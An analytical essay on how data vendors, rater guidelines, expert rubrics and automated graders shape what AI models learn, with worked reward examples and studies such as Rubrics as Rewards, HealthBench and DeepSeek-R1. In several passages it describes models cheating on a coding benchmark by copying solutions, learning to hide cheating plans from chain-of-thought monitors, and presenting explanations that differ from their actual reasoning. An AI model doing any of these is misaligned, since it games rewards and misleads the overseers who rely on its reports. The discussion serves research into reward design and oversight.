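Much of the guidance consists of fine distinctions between similar prompts. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may answer "how do people break into office buildings?" by saying in general terms that they avoid security and look for unlocked entrances. It can't give instructions for making a 3D gun, though it can explain how manufacturers make guns and compare types of weapon. It should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda, but it can tell an inoffensive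 joke about gay people.

These are rules about content, but the office-building pair also contains a rule for inferring a user's intent. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher on digital labor, told Inc. that raters have to work out whether a user is curious or dangerous. The visible difference in this pair is between "I" and "people", so the wording of the question becomes the evidence of intent. But a burglar can easily ask about people in general, and a model rewarded under this rule might learn to judge intent almost entirely from the pronoun.

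The guidance also affects what counts as a good argument in science and medicine. According to Inc., it gave weight to professional expertise and consensus as a general rule. Raters who applied this strictly would mark down a well-argued answer that used new evidence to challenge accepted opinion. Requests for medical advice, however, were to get only a disclaimer and a referral to a professional.

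The instruction that raters mark claims that AI is taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety" has perhaps drawn more attention than it deserves. Le Bonniec sees it as "techno-solutionist" thinking. But the label may simply have sorted outputs by whether they could help someone do harm, which a reply about an AI takeover usually couldn't. If so, whoever wrote the instruction took no position on the risk of a takeover.

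The rules may have been Surge's own or a customer's. According to the introduction, most of the changes "allow the chatbots to do MORE than we allowed them to do before", but "we" could mean Surge or a customer whose text Surge passed on. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research", and that the examples were deliberately provocative so that models could learn to recognize danger. The claim about the document's age is hard to reconcile with an update made one year before Inc.'s story. The claim about internal research is more plausible, since a vendor may well pay its own raters to test methods. A customer may have approved all of the guidance if Surge's account is wrong. If the account is right, the guidance shows what rules Surge writes on its own, though they may never have affected a customer's model.

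Even 83 pages of rules leave a good deal open to interpretation. Futurism points out that the rule against encouraging anything illegal is vague, because laws differ from country to country. Inc. also quotes a line saying that raters who mark something unsafe but personally think it is fine may be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". So where the rules are unclear, raters are supposed to interpret them partly by their own sense of what is acceptable.

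Scale AI had left training documents open to the public earlier in 2025, according to Inc., and restricted them after Business Insider reported that they were accessible. As with the Project Lily guides, we can't tell from the exposure who wrote the documents, and leaks seldom include the emails that would settle the question.

### What Surge's customers say it does

Vendors advertise that they help write guidelines. On Surge AI's website, a vice president of product at an unnamed AI startup credits Surge's team with help at every stage, from deciding what types of data to collect to "designing our tasks and guidelines". The vice president says the startup expected to take a year to train new models on human feedback but took a month. A vice president of engineering at a large technology company says Surge redesigned the company's data collection methods after 18 months of failed attempts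 with other providers.

The startup presumably approved the guidelines, since it worked on them with Surge. But a customer's approval means less when it has just hired the guidelines' author for knowing more about the subject, as with Handshake's oil and gas work.

A testimonial on the same page fits the opposite view. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, compares collecting data through Surge to "launching a job on a cluster", meaning running a program on a bank of computers. A researcher who launches such a job has already decided what it will do. Both descriptions can be accurate, because customers differ in how much they want to specify. Surge chose these quotations to win business, so they don't show which arrangement is usual. Surge also mentions work with OpenAI on mathematical word problems and with Stanford and New York University on learning to reason, but doesn't explain who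 wrote the instructions for either.

### Categories in Buenos Aires and Sofia

Researchers who visit vendors can see how unclear cases get settled, which leaked documents rarely show. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on fieldwork from mid-2019 at two companies that label images. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers, many from very poor neighborhoods. The other, in Sofia, relied on about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East. The researchers watched projects and sat with workers over several weeks. They also held 24 interviews, including some with managers at other vendors and staff at a Berlin firm that buys labeled images.

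The researchers found that workers nearly always deferred to clients' categories. For a face-recognition project in Sofia, the client emailed a short list of age bands and seven ethnic groups, and workers sorted photographs of strangers into them. The worker who managed the project remembered no questions about it. The company's founder said that when in doubt, it usually obeyed the client, whose interpretation usually made sense. In Buenos Aires, a reviewer said she had been sure of her reading of some instructions until the client corrected her, and then decided she had been wrong all along. The researchers call this imposition and argue that it works because workers come to see the imposed categories as obvious.

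The procedure for settling doubts complicates the view that the buyer decides, which the evidence so far supports. In Buenos Aires, a worker with a question asked a reviewer. If the reviewer couldn't answer it, the question went to the team leader, then to a quality analyst, and to the client only if all of them failed. The client therefore did not hear about cases that the vendor's staff found easy and answered in their own way. The project manager's ruling on "clearer" could be one of these.

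On one project, the client had set no categories. A large local company was testing several vendors and sent each the same job, to count and classify the vehicles at a gas station from camera footage. The workers in Buenos Aires agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then argued about whether an SUV is a car and whether ambulances need their own class. The team leader and the quality analyst approved the additions. The vendor did write the scheme here, but the analyst described the task as guessing what the client would value most. A vendor that fills a gap this way contributes its guess about what the client wants. A project manager might likewise favor subtraction because she imagines that the laboratory's researchers are mathematicians who would want it.

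Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, widened the study to three online platforms with workers in Venezuela. They analyzed 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients between 2019 and 2021. They also studied a vendor in Buenos Aires, which they call Alamo. It is almost certainly the same company as in the earlier study, since several of the code names match. One vehicle-labeling project may also be the earlier gas station project. The two papers therefore should not count as independent evidence about vendors in Argentina.

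The later paper adds a clear case of shared authorship. Alamo's most important client, an e-commerce corporation, wrote its instructions together with Alamo's project managers and team leaders, who then answered the workers' questions. For other projects, Alamo held meetings for "criteria alignment" to make sure that everybody on the team thought the same way before starting. Managers filtered workers' concerns, which hardly ever reached the client. A disagreement about the instructions could be settled in a meeting, and the client would see only the uniform labels that resulted.

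Workers on the platforms often had nobody to ask. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker, described labeling hateful posts using examples much simpler than the posts themselves. He had to interpret each post, and the client marked him wrong if his interpretation differed from its unstated standard. Other workers wrote guides for one another in Spanish, with translations, definitions and advice on avoiding bans. Some of the instructions that workers followed in practice came from other workers, and neither the client nor the platform had approved them.

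The fieldwork covered image labeling, search rating and content moderation. The workers were poor and many feared losing their jobs, which must have made them more willing to obey than a lawyer or mathematician with other income. The fieldwork is most useful for showing how a question is passed along within a vendor, because modern reasoning projects also have raters, reviewers and managers between an ambiguous instruction and the laboratory.

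### When raters copy the examples

A project manager who decides what "clearer" means will probably attach a sample solution. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how strongly such examples can steer people. It examined 14 datasets used to test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions that contained about eight examples on average.

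For each dataset, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples and searched for it in the questions that workers wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the collected data. In Quoref, a dataset about working out whom or what a word refers to, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. Almost 60% of the questions asked for somebody's name in nearly the same words, compared with 36% of the examples.

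When Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the main patterns became much rarer. That is fairly good evidence that the examples caused most of the repetition in those two. Some patterns might still come from the task itself, since questions about duration will often begin with "how long" whatever the examples look like. Parmar and colleagues respond that people could also ask for "the duration of" something.

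They then trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. Smaller models scored an average of 55.9 on new questions of the same form and 42.2 on the rest, while larger models scored 54.5 and 50. With the full training data, the gap shrank to about 7% for the smaller models and 3% for the larger ones. Today's models are far larger than any in this experiment, so the figures are a poor guide to how a few examples would affect them.

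The experiment also measured word patterns in questions, and starting a question with "how long" doesn't imply bad reasoning. The closest equivalent in current labeling work is the reasoning trace, which a person also writes after reading examples. If every sample trace in a project's guidelines solves counting problems by subtraction, raters who write new traces may well do the same, even though no rule tells them to. Researchers chose the examples in 2022, but at a vendor, whoever prepares the training slides can have the same influence without meaning to set a rule.

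### One list and an unknown number of others

The source list is the strongest evidence that laboratories do not control the whole specification, since Anthropic says it did not know the list existed. The list determined which evidence raters could cite. Anthropic might have looked harder at a rule about reasoning than at a list of websites, but it could not judge whether a rule was merely administrative without knowing that the rule existed.

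The other evidence for this view is weaker. Surge says that its safety guidance was for research, and the startup's executive mentions help without making clear who made the final decisions. Miceli and colleagues describe the gas station case as an exception to the usual procedure, so vendors seldom wrote the categories alone at the companies they visited. No vendor wrote the instructions for InstructGPT either. None of these documents contains a vendor's rule for choosing between two valid lines of reasoning.

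Nobody can estimate from leaks how common vendor authorship is. A document becomes public because somebody forgot to restrict a link, and the two described here in detail both come from Surge. Many other vendors may have written similar lists, or Surge may have been unusual.

Better evidence probably exists in vendors' own files. Alamo recorded every change its clients asked for so that, in a dispute, it could prove it had followed instructions. A similar log for a reasoning project would show which rules came from the laboratory and which the vendor had added. Miceli and colleagues propose that datasets come with documentation of matters such as who resolved discrepancies, though confidentiality agreements would be an obstacle. Laboratories could ask for such logs today, but the logs would be useful only if the laboratories read them. An Alamo analyst told Miceli and Posada that some clients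 insisted on receiving the company's monthly report on the work and its problems but never looked at it.

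## The view that vendors supply expert judgment

A laboratory might leave a vendor's additions unread because it is paying for knowledge it doesn't have. Few machine-learning researchers know how a banker values a company or when a doctor orders a scan for a headache, so they would struggle to write good guidelines on either. Mercor and similar marketplaces argue that lawyers, doctors and mathematicians know which methods are sound in their own fields, and that the vendor's service is to find these experts and record their standards. In Coyne's terms, their ratings are evidence, and a laboratory that overrules them discards the expertise it paid for.

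Professionals have never written down much of this knowledge. Mercor's Brendan Foody said on Conversations with Tyler that in many areas of law the right approach exists mostly in experts' heads.

Experts seem to judge differently from ordinary users, at least in medicine. For *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians relabeled each pair of answers to real users' health questions. They matched the users' original choices only 60 to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and agreed with one another more often than with the users. Replacing lay raters with doctors would therefore change many of the labels a laboratory trains on, though these figures don't separate disagreements about medical reasoning from disagreements about tone or length.

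The rubrics that experts write for customers are mostly private. The public evidence comes from research papers, some of them by vendors, and from published tests.

### Taste and checklists

Foody divides data into material a model can read and ways of measuring the model's success, such as a rubric, a question with a known answer or a unit test for code. He considers the measures more valuable because a model can attempt the same problem many times and learn from its scores. He chose a rubric even for poetry. It might reward a poem for evoking a certain idea and penalize it for using a certain phrase.

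Cowen replied that Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment*, had essentially defined taste as what a rubric cannot capture. If the experts are valuable for their taste, a checklist would miss what the laboratory is paying for. Foody answered that people with taste could instead choose between pairs of outputs until the model learned their preferences.

With that answer, he gives up on the kind of data he values most, and nobody can check whether a poet picked the better poem or the more familiar one.

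Foody could have pointed out that a rubric doesn't have to state a general rule of taste. Experts usually write one for a single question, and a banker can use all her judgment about a particular company when deciding what a good answer should contain. Cowen's objection still applies when the model produces a good answer she did not foresee, because the grader has only her list.

### From a checklist to a reward

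Suppose the banker writes a rubric for a question about what a private company is worth. The rubric gives 5 points for a correct value, 3 for using a discounted cash flow, and 2 for stating a growth assumption. A discounted cash flow estimates the cash the company will generate in future years and converts it into today's money.

One answer does all of this and scores 10. Another uses the prices buyers have paid for similar companies, arrives at the same value and states the expected growth rate. It scores 7, although bankers use both methods and both answers are correct.

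In training, the grading model reads the question, the answer and each criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, turn these decisions into a reward with a weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The answer that compares similar companies gets (5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.7. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. If the banker had asked only for the correct value, both answers would get 1.

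A common training method called GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If half the answers use a discounted cash flow and receive a reward of 1, and half compare similar companies and receive 0.7, the average is 0.85, so training pushes the model away from the second method every time the question comes up.

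Lowering the weight may not help. In its standard form, GRPO divides each answer's distance from the average reward by the standard deviation of the rewards. In this example both are 0.15, so the two kinds of answer get +1 and −1. If the discounted cash flow earned 1 point instead of 3, the rewards would be 1 and 0.875, but the two kinds of answer would still get +1 and −1. Listing the method is enough to produce this gap when the answers differ only in method, but the weight matters more when they also differ in other ways.

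An answer can earn the growth criterion's 2 points by stating that it assumes 3% growth, even if the calculation never uses the figure. A model rewarded for such sentences may learn to add them everywhere.

A careful rubric can also catch bad reasoning that checking only the final answer would miss. If the banker's rubric gave credit only when the growth assumption enters the calculation, the empty sentence would earn nothing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in mathematics that penalizes spurious steps even when the result is right. OpenAI's *FrontierScience* test uses rubrics to grade how a model works through a research task. Scientists who have doctorates or are studying for them wrote and verified the problems.

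### Scale AI's experiment

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics work as a training signal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. A larger language model wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, either by checking each criterion separately, as the formula above requires, or by reading the whole rubric and giving a single rating from 1 to 10.

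The researchers compared training on question-specific rubrics with training on GPT-4o-mini's ratings alone, on its ratings of how well each answer matched a reference answer, and on a fixed list of generic criteria. A single rating guided by the rubric worked best overall. It beat the rating without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. The advantage over ratings against a reference answer was small. The generic list did worse than rubrics written for each question, which fits the idea that expert judgment about the particular case matters.

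GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may come from learning to write answers that it scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain this way because each question has one correct option.

To test rubrics written by experts, which had not been used so far, the researchers trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

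| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The researchers call the last two results comparable, which seems fair for a gap of 1.1 points with no reported margin of error. Expert knowledge did help, since access to reference answers raised the score from 32.0% to 35.9%. But with those answers, the model could write rubrics about as good as the physicians' own. If this holds in other fields, laboratories may need to buy experts' answers but not their rubrics. Scale sells both, so the result doesn't obviously serve its interests.

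The paper's sample rubrics suggest what an expert might still add. One question concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer uses a formula that gives 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, then recommends about 150 for the first four hours because a full correction would be risky. GPT-4o wrote the rubric, which counts both the formula and the recommended dose as essential and gives further credit for showing the multiplication. But the formula doesn't produce the 150. With the weights the researchers used for their formula-based rewards, an answer that recommends and justifies the same dose without this calculation would get about 0.68, even if it meets every other criterion. The rubric treats the calculation almost exactly as the banker's rubric treats the comparison with similar companies.

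One chemistry sample asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers that a chemist would presumably have noticed. The rubric repeats the misspelling and gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers change solubility.

The researchers also removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional. The score was 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them, so choosing the criteria may matter more than weighting them.

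### How far doctors agree

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is probably the best-known set of rubrics written by physicians. It has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative points are for content that a good answer would avoid.

OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met specific criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, though usually only two judged each case. Very little of the variation in verdicts came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation was unclear or left out information, but in only 13.4% when the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain.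 A vendor could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by writing clearer tasks, though this effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Grading models seem to agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. The usual measure is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and criteria it fails (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). HealthBench reported 0.709 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries, checked 3,000 of the judgments and found 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 among physicians. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, physicians scored higher than the models on 52 conversations, at 0.728 against 0.667 to 0.674 for grading models other than GPT-4.1. Neither result supports treating a single doctor's verdict as the profession's view.

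These figures cover only the 34 criteria that HealthBench calls its consensus criteria, so they don't show how much doctors agree about the thousands of others. They also measure agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion, and a doctor can agree that an answer lacks a certain formula but think the criterion shouldn't have required it.

More specific criteria can improve agreement. *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of AI health assistants, replaced broad principles with a tree of yes/no criteria. Agreement with a panel of six clinicians rose from 0.431 to 0.787 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

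But specific criteria can also be unfair to answers that use other methods. Two bankers would rarely disagree about whether an answer uses a discounted cash flow. The criterion "uses a suitable valuation method" would treat answers that use other methods fairly, but graders would probably disagree about it more often. Borgohain and Mariathas found slightly more disagreement where criteria called for a value judgment. A vendor that measures the quality of its rubrics by how often graders agree has a reason to prefer the narrow criterion, even though the broad one better reflects what bankers know.

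### How Mercor chose its experts

Mercor's paper *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 137 experts, with an average of more than seven years of industry experience, worked on an extended version of APEX, the company's test of professional work. Candidates first had a 30- to 45-minute interview. Those who showed excellent knowledge and strong communication and reasoning were then paid to take a one- to two-hour test in writing prompts and rubrics.

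Mercor therefore decided who counted as an expert. It also gave priority to people who had labeled data before, who may already have learned what vendors want a rubric to look like. It would probably not select an excellent litigator who couldn't turn her judgment into pass-or-fail statements.

Mercor's rules also limited what the chosen experts could record. Each criterion had to be objective, specific and understandable on its own. Reviewers checked the rubric and could reject a prompt or ask for changes to it. Mercor banned sources behind a paywall, so a lawyer could not build a task on the subscription databases she probably uses at work. The average number of criteria per task fell from about 29 in the first version to about 15 in the extended one, partly because Mercor removed criteria it considered excessive.

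In the published banking example, the model must calculate the returns from buying a European distributor of heating and cooling equipment under two scenarios. Each of the rubric's ten criteria requires a number within a narrow range, such as an annual return between 29.49% and 30.09%. None rewards a particular method, so this rubric avoids the problem in the valuation example. But the prompt specifies how to split the profits and in what order, which leaves the model little to decide. The rubric tests whether a model can follow a banker's instructions accurately, and records almost nothing of the unwritten knowledge that Foody described, including what the banker knows about choosing an approach. Rubrics for law or medicine may capture more of this knowledge.

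Mercor keeps the 400 tasks of the extended test private but has released 100 separate examples. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later test of AI agents, released all 480 tasks with their rubrics and model answers. Bankers, consultants and lawyers outside the project can therefore check whether its criteria reject methods they would accept.

Foody wants his experts to disagree somewhat, so that models also learn about unusual cases. The vendor partly determines how much of that disagreement remains. Cowen worried about the pool of experts because Mercor can hire only living poets, and he distrusts most contemporary poets and thinks the best poetry is old. Foody guessed that models would eventually learn the tastes of every era.

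### Errors in the answer keys

Other specialists can check an expert's answer when it is a matter of fact. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI organized. Outside specialists wrote its 2,500 very hard questions and the answers.

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used one of its tools and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. About 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when judged against published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the literature supported about half the answers and that about a fifth depended on interpretation.

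One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 and gave oganesson as the answer. The question's writer knew some chemistry, but another chemist would immediately object that scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms and expect it to be a solid. Reviewers did not have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes.

A conflict with published research doesn't prove an answer wrong, and FutureHouse was also demonstrating its own product. The organizers ran a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure for health questions would have been 25%. They argued that this much disagreement is normal for difficult tests. Even if they are right, a reward based on such an answer key would still count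 one side of the disagreement as wrong.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding test from Scale AI, are broken. The benchmark takes tasks from real software projects and runs tests on the model's code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it in February, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit of the public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

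Some tests were so strict that they rejected working code for lacking details the instructions never mentioned. In a reply to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who had independently audited the whole set considered 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the same class names, the labels a programmer gives to parts of a program, that the original developer had chosen. A programmer who picks other names is in the same position as the banker who compares similar companies.

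The best models still passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the broken tests were too lax, so incomplete solutions could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

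The strict tests don't count directly against hired experts, because developers wrote them to check their own changes, not as a general standard. OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write tests specifically for models. That is close to what the marketplaces sell, but the oganesson question shows that specialists also make mistakes when they write specifically for models.

### Choosing tasks that models fail

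Ríos traces the errors in Humanity's Last Exam to the way the organizers selected questions. They kept a question only if the leading models failed it, and a correct answer counts as a failure when the answer key is wrong.

Such a rule can turn a small error rate into a much larger one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answer keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The organizers keep the 190 sound questions that the models got wrong, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. Faulty questions then make up about 21% of the test, compared with 5% of the submissions. The actual share of faulty submissions is unknown, but a test like this can contain many errors even when the experts are careful.

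Commercial vendors also look for failures, since customers have little reason to pay for tasks their models already do well. Foody said he wants tests that models are bad at and that correspond to valuable work. He said the only technical knowledge an expert needs is how to find the model's mistakes.

This also affects whose knowledge vendors record. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examines 29 tests, chosen partly because leading models had not yet mastered them. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task covered by at least five test questions. The tests heavily cover the tasks AI could affect in lawyers' work, but barely any of those in the work of legal secretaries or court clerks. Mercor calls the results provisional, and the selection leaves out work that models already do well. Still, a legal secretary may know better than a lawyer how a filing goes wrong, and few tests at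 present would record that knowledge.

Requiring tasks that the model fails can even reward an expert for accepting only one method. Suppose a model usually values companies by comparing them with similar ones, and does it well. A banker who has to submit a task the model fails could search for a company where that method gives the wrong answer, which takes skill and time. Or she could ask for a valuation and add a criterion that requires a discounted cash flow analysis. The model would lose points on both tasks, and a reviewer who checks only that the model fails and the criterion is clear would approve both.

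## The view that automatic scoring is replacing vendors' raters

The last of the four views is that laboratories will increasingly reward reasoning by having a program compare the model's answer with a known one, and will have models grade the rest from written principles. Vendors' raters would matter less because they would supply fewer of the judgments that train a model. The banker's extra criterion, for example, would have no effect if a program compared the model's valuation with a known figure.

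Costs favor this view. A laboratory pays raters for every comparison, while a program can score another million answers for the price of running it. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, also mentions Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the claim that computing power is worth more to AI than human expertise. According to Contrary, most AI researchers accept this claim, which suggests that paying experts to label huge datasets is a poor use of money.

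### Rewards a program can compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published the best-known example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a model that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and gave it mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The model made several attempts at each problem, writing its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A program then gave each attempt an accuracy reward, based on whether a mathematical answer matched the known one or code passed its tests, and a format reward, based only on whether the model had used the markers correctly. GRPO, the training method from the valuation example, made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely, and the model moved on to new problems.

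DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. During training, its success rate on single attempts at the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This training included no worked solutions, yet the model learned to reason at greater length and to recheck its own steps.

The counting-problem solution with two errors that cancel would still earn this reward. But a model that forgets to add back the overlap will get most other counting problems wrong, so over thousands of problems the bad method should earn less reward than a correct one. This reasonably answers the worry that outcome supervision rewards luck, though a shortcut that nearly always works could still survive training.

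DeepSeek also tried process reward models and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and telling whether an intermediate step was correct. Models labeled steps poorly, people could not label enough of them, and the model being trained could exploit a learned judge. These problems count against the kind of step labels that raters produced for PRM800K.

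DeepSeek brought people back into the process to make the reasoning readable, because R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to follow. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of long worked examples, some of them R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had cleaned up, and trained the model to imitate them. It then added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance but suited human readers. In the last stage, learned reward models scored answers to general questions that no program could check. Whoever recruited and instructed the annotators had some say in what R1's reasoning looks like, even though a program supplied the reward for mathematics.

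### Grading from written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) shows clearly, step by step, how a model could take over judgments that a program can't make, though models have changed a great deal since then.

The researchers began with a model already trained on people's ratings to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Each time, they asked the model to criticize its answer using a principle from a short written list, and then to write a better answer. They trained the model to imitate these revised answers.

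Next, the revised model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a grading model used a principle to choose the better one. The researchers recorded the grading model's confidence as probabilities, so a label might give the first answer 0.8 and the second 0.2. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the revised model further. Sixteen principles, which the researchers said they had chosen in a fairly ad hoc way, replaced human labels for harmlessness, but Anthropic still used people's comparisons for helpfulness.

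This method can take authority away from a vendor. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example replaces its three hundred raters with a grading model and instructs it to prefer the clearer of two correct solutions. The project manager no longer rules on what "clearer" means. But the word is just as ambiguous as before, and how the grading model applies it will depend on the model's training. If that training included comparisons made under the project manager's old ruling, the model may keep choosing subtraction. The laboratory can correct this more easily than it could with raters, by rewording the principle, grading everything again and counting how often each method wins.

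Scale AI's medical experiment gives this view some support outside mathematics, because a model with access to reference answers wrote rubrics that were about as useful for training as the ones physicians wrote.

### Reasoning the grader does not see

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Laboratories often hide it from users, who see only the answer and any explanation it contains. That explanation doesn't have to match the chain of thought. A model could write out the numbers from 1 to 100 in its chain of thought, cross out the multiples of 2 and 5, and count the 40 that remain. It could then present the subtraction method in its answer because that makes a tidier explanation. Anyone who grades the answer is judging the method it presents, which may not be the one the model used.

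On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, outlines the guidelines and lists preventing training on the chain of thought among OpenAI's technical safeguards.

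The purpose is to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring. If a grader punishes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made a different safety argument in 2023, when they hoped to reward a chain of thought that people had endorsed. The two positions can be reconciled because the raters for PRM800K labeled complete solutions with no separate hidden reasoning. But a laboratory that followed the new guidelines could not use a reward model trained on such labels to score hidden reasoning.

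If OpenAI follows its own guidelines, vendors therefore lose one way to influence reasoning, because their rubrics could no longer give or withhold points for a line in the hidden chain of thought during reinforcement learning. A published recommendation doesn't prove what happened in any training run, and OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

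Laboratories also differ in which parts of a response they grade. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek graded helpfulness from the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but it graded harmlessness from the whole response, including the reasoning.

Vendors can still supply demonstrations of reasoning. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and a laboratory can train a model to imitate written reasoning traces before that stage. When the mathematician on Outlier corrected a faulty line and let the model continue, he was helping to write a chain of thought for another model to copy. Hiding that second model's later chains of thought from graders would not undo what it had learned from the one he helped write.

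Rubrics for visible answers can affect hidden reasoning too. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the counting problem. In five it thinks in terms of subtraction, and it presents subtraction in four of those answers. In the other five it thinks in terms of last digits, and it presents subtraction in only one. A grader that sees only the answers applies a vendor's rubric, giving 1 point to each answer that presents subtraction and 0 to any other. The attempts that used subtraction in the hidden reasoning average 0.8 points, and those that used last digits average 0.2. GRPO changes the probability of everything the model wrote in an attempt, normally including the chain of thought, so the model will tend to think in terms of subtraction more often.

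The link is weaker if the model can easily present a method it didn't use. It might then keep using last digits to find the answer and learn to add a subtraction argument for the grader. In that case, the vendor has changed the explanation people read but not the reasoning that produced the answer.

### An accounts office with eight duplicate payments

People who doubt that vendors are losing authority can point to the work vendors now sell. Vendors can also influence reasoning by designing tasks. Surge's experts write rubrics and verifiers, the checks used to decide whether a model has succeeded, and Outlier's raters have corrected reasoning traces. Contrary Research argues that human data work has changed with each shift in AI research but never disappeared. It says that, as of August 2026, Surge marketed reinforcement learning environments as its biggest product.

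A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace with built-in scoring, where a model practices a job by using software. *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* (Foody, 2026) divides an environment into the software, the tasks the model must complete, and the verifiers. A verifier can be a program, so an environment can produce verifiable rewards without a rater looking at the model's work.

Suppose a vendor builds a simulated accounts office. The model gets a ledger of 400 payments from March and has to list the eight that the company made twice. An accountant could search for repeated invoice numbers, open the invoices and compare what each supplier delivered, or ask the suppliers whether they were overpaid. The vendor provides a spreadsheet and a folder of scanned invoices but no email, so the model can't contact suppliers. The vendor also limits the model to 100 actions, too few to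 open every invoice one at a time. The success test gives 1 point if the model's list matches the eight payments exactly and 0 otherwise.

The engineer who built the office made the duplicates by copying eight rows of the ledger. Each copy has the same invoice number as its original, so one search for repeated numbers finds all eight, and the model learns to run that search and stop. In a real office, somebody might enter an invoice as "1043" one week and "INV-1043" the next, and the search would miss it. If the engineer had included a few cases like that, the model would have had to compare amounts and dates, then open the suspicious invoices. Both versions of the office automatically check only the answer, not the method, but they teach the model different ways of working.

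The exact-match test also discourages caution. A good accountant might list seven duplicates and tell her manager she was unsure about the eighth. The model would get no credit for doing the same, so it would do better to guess.

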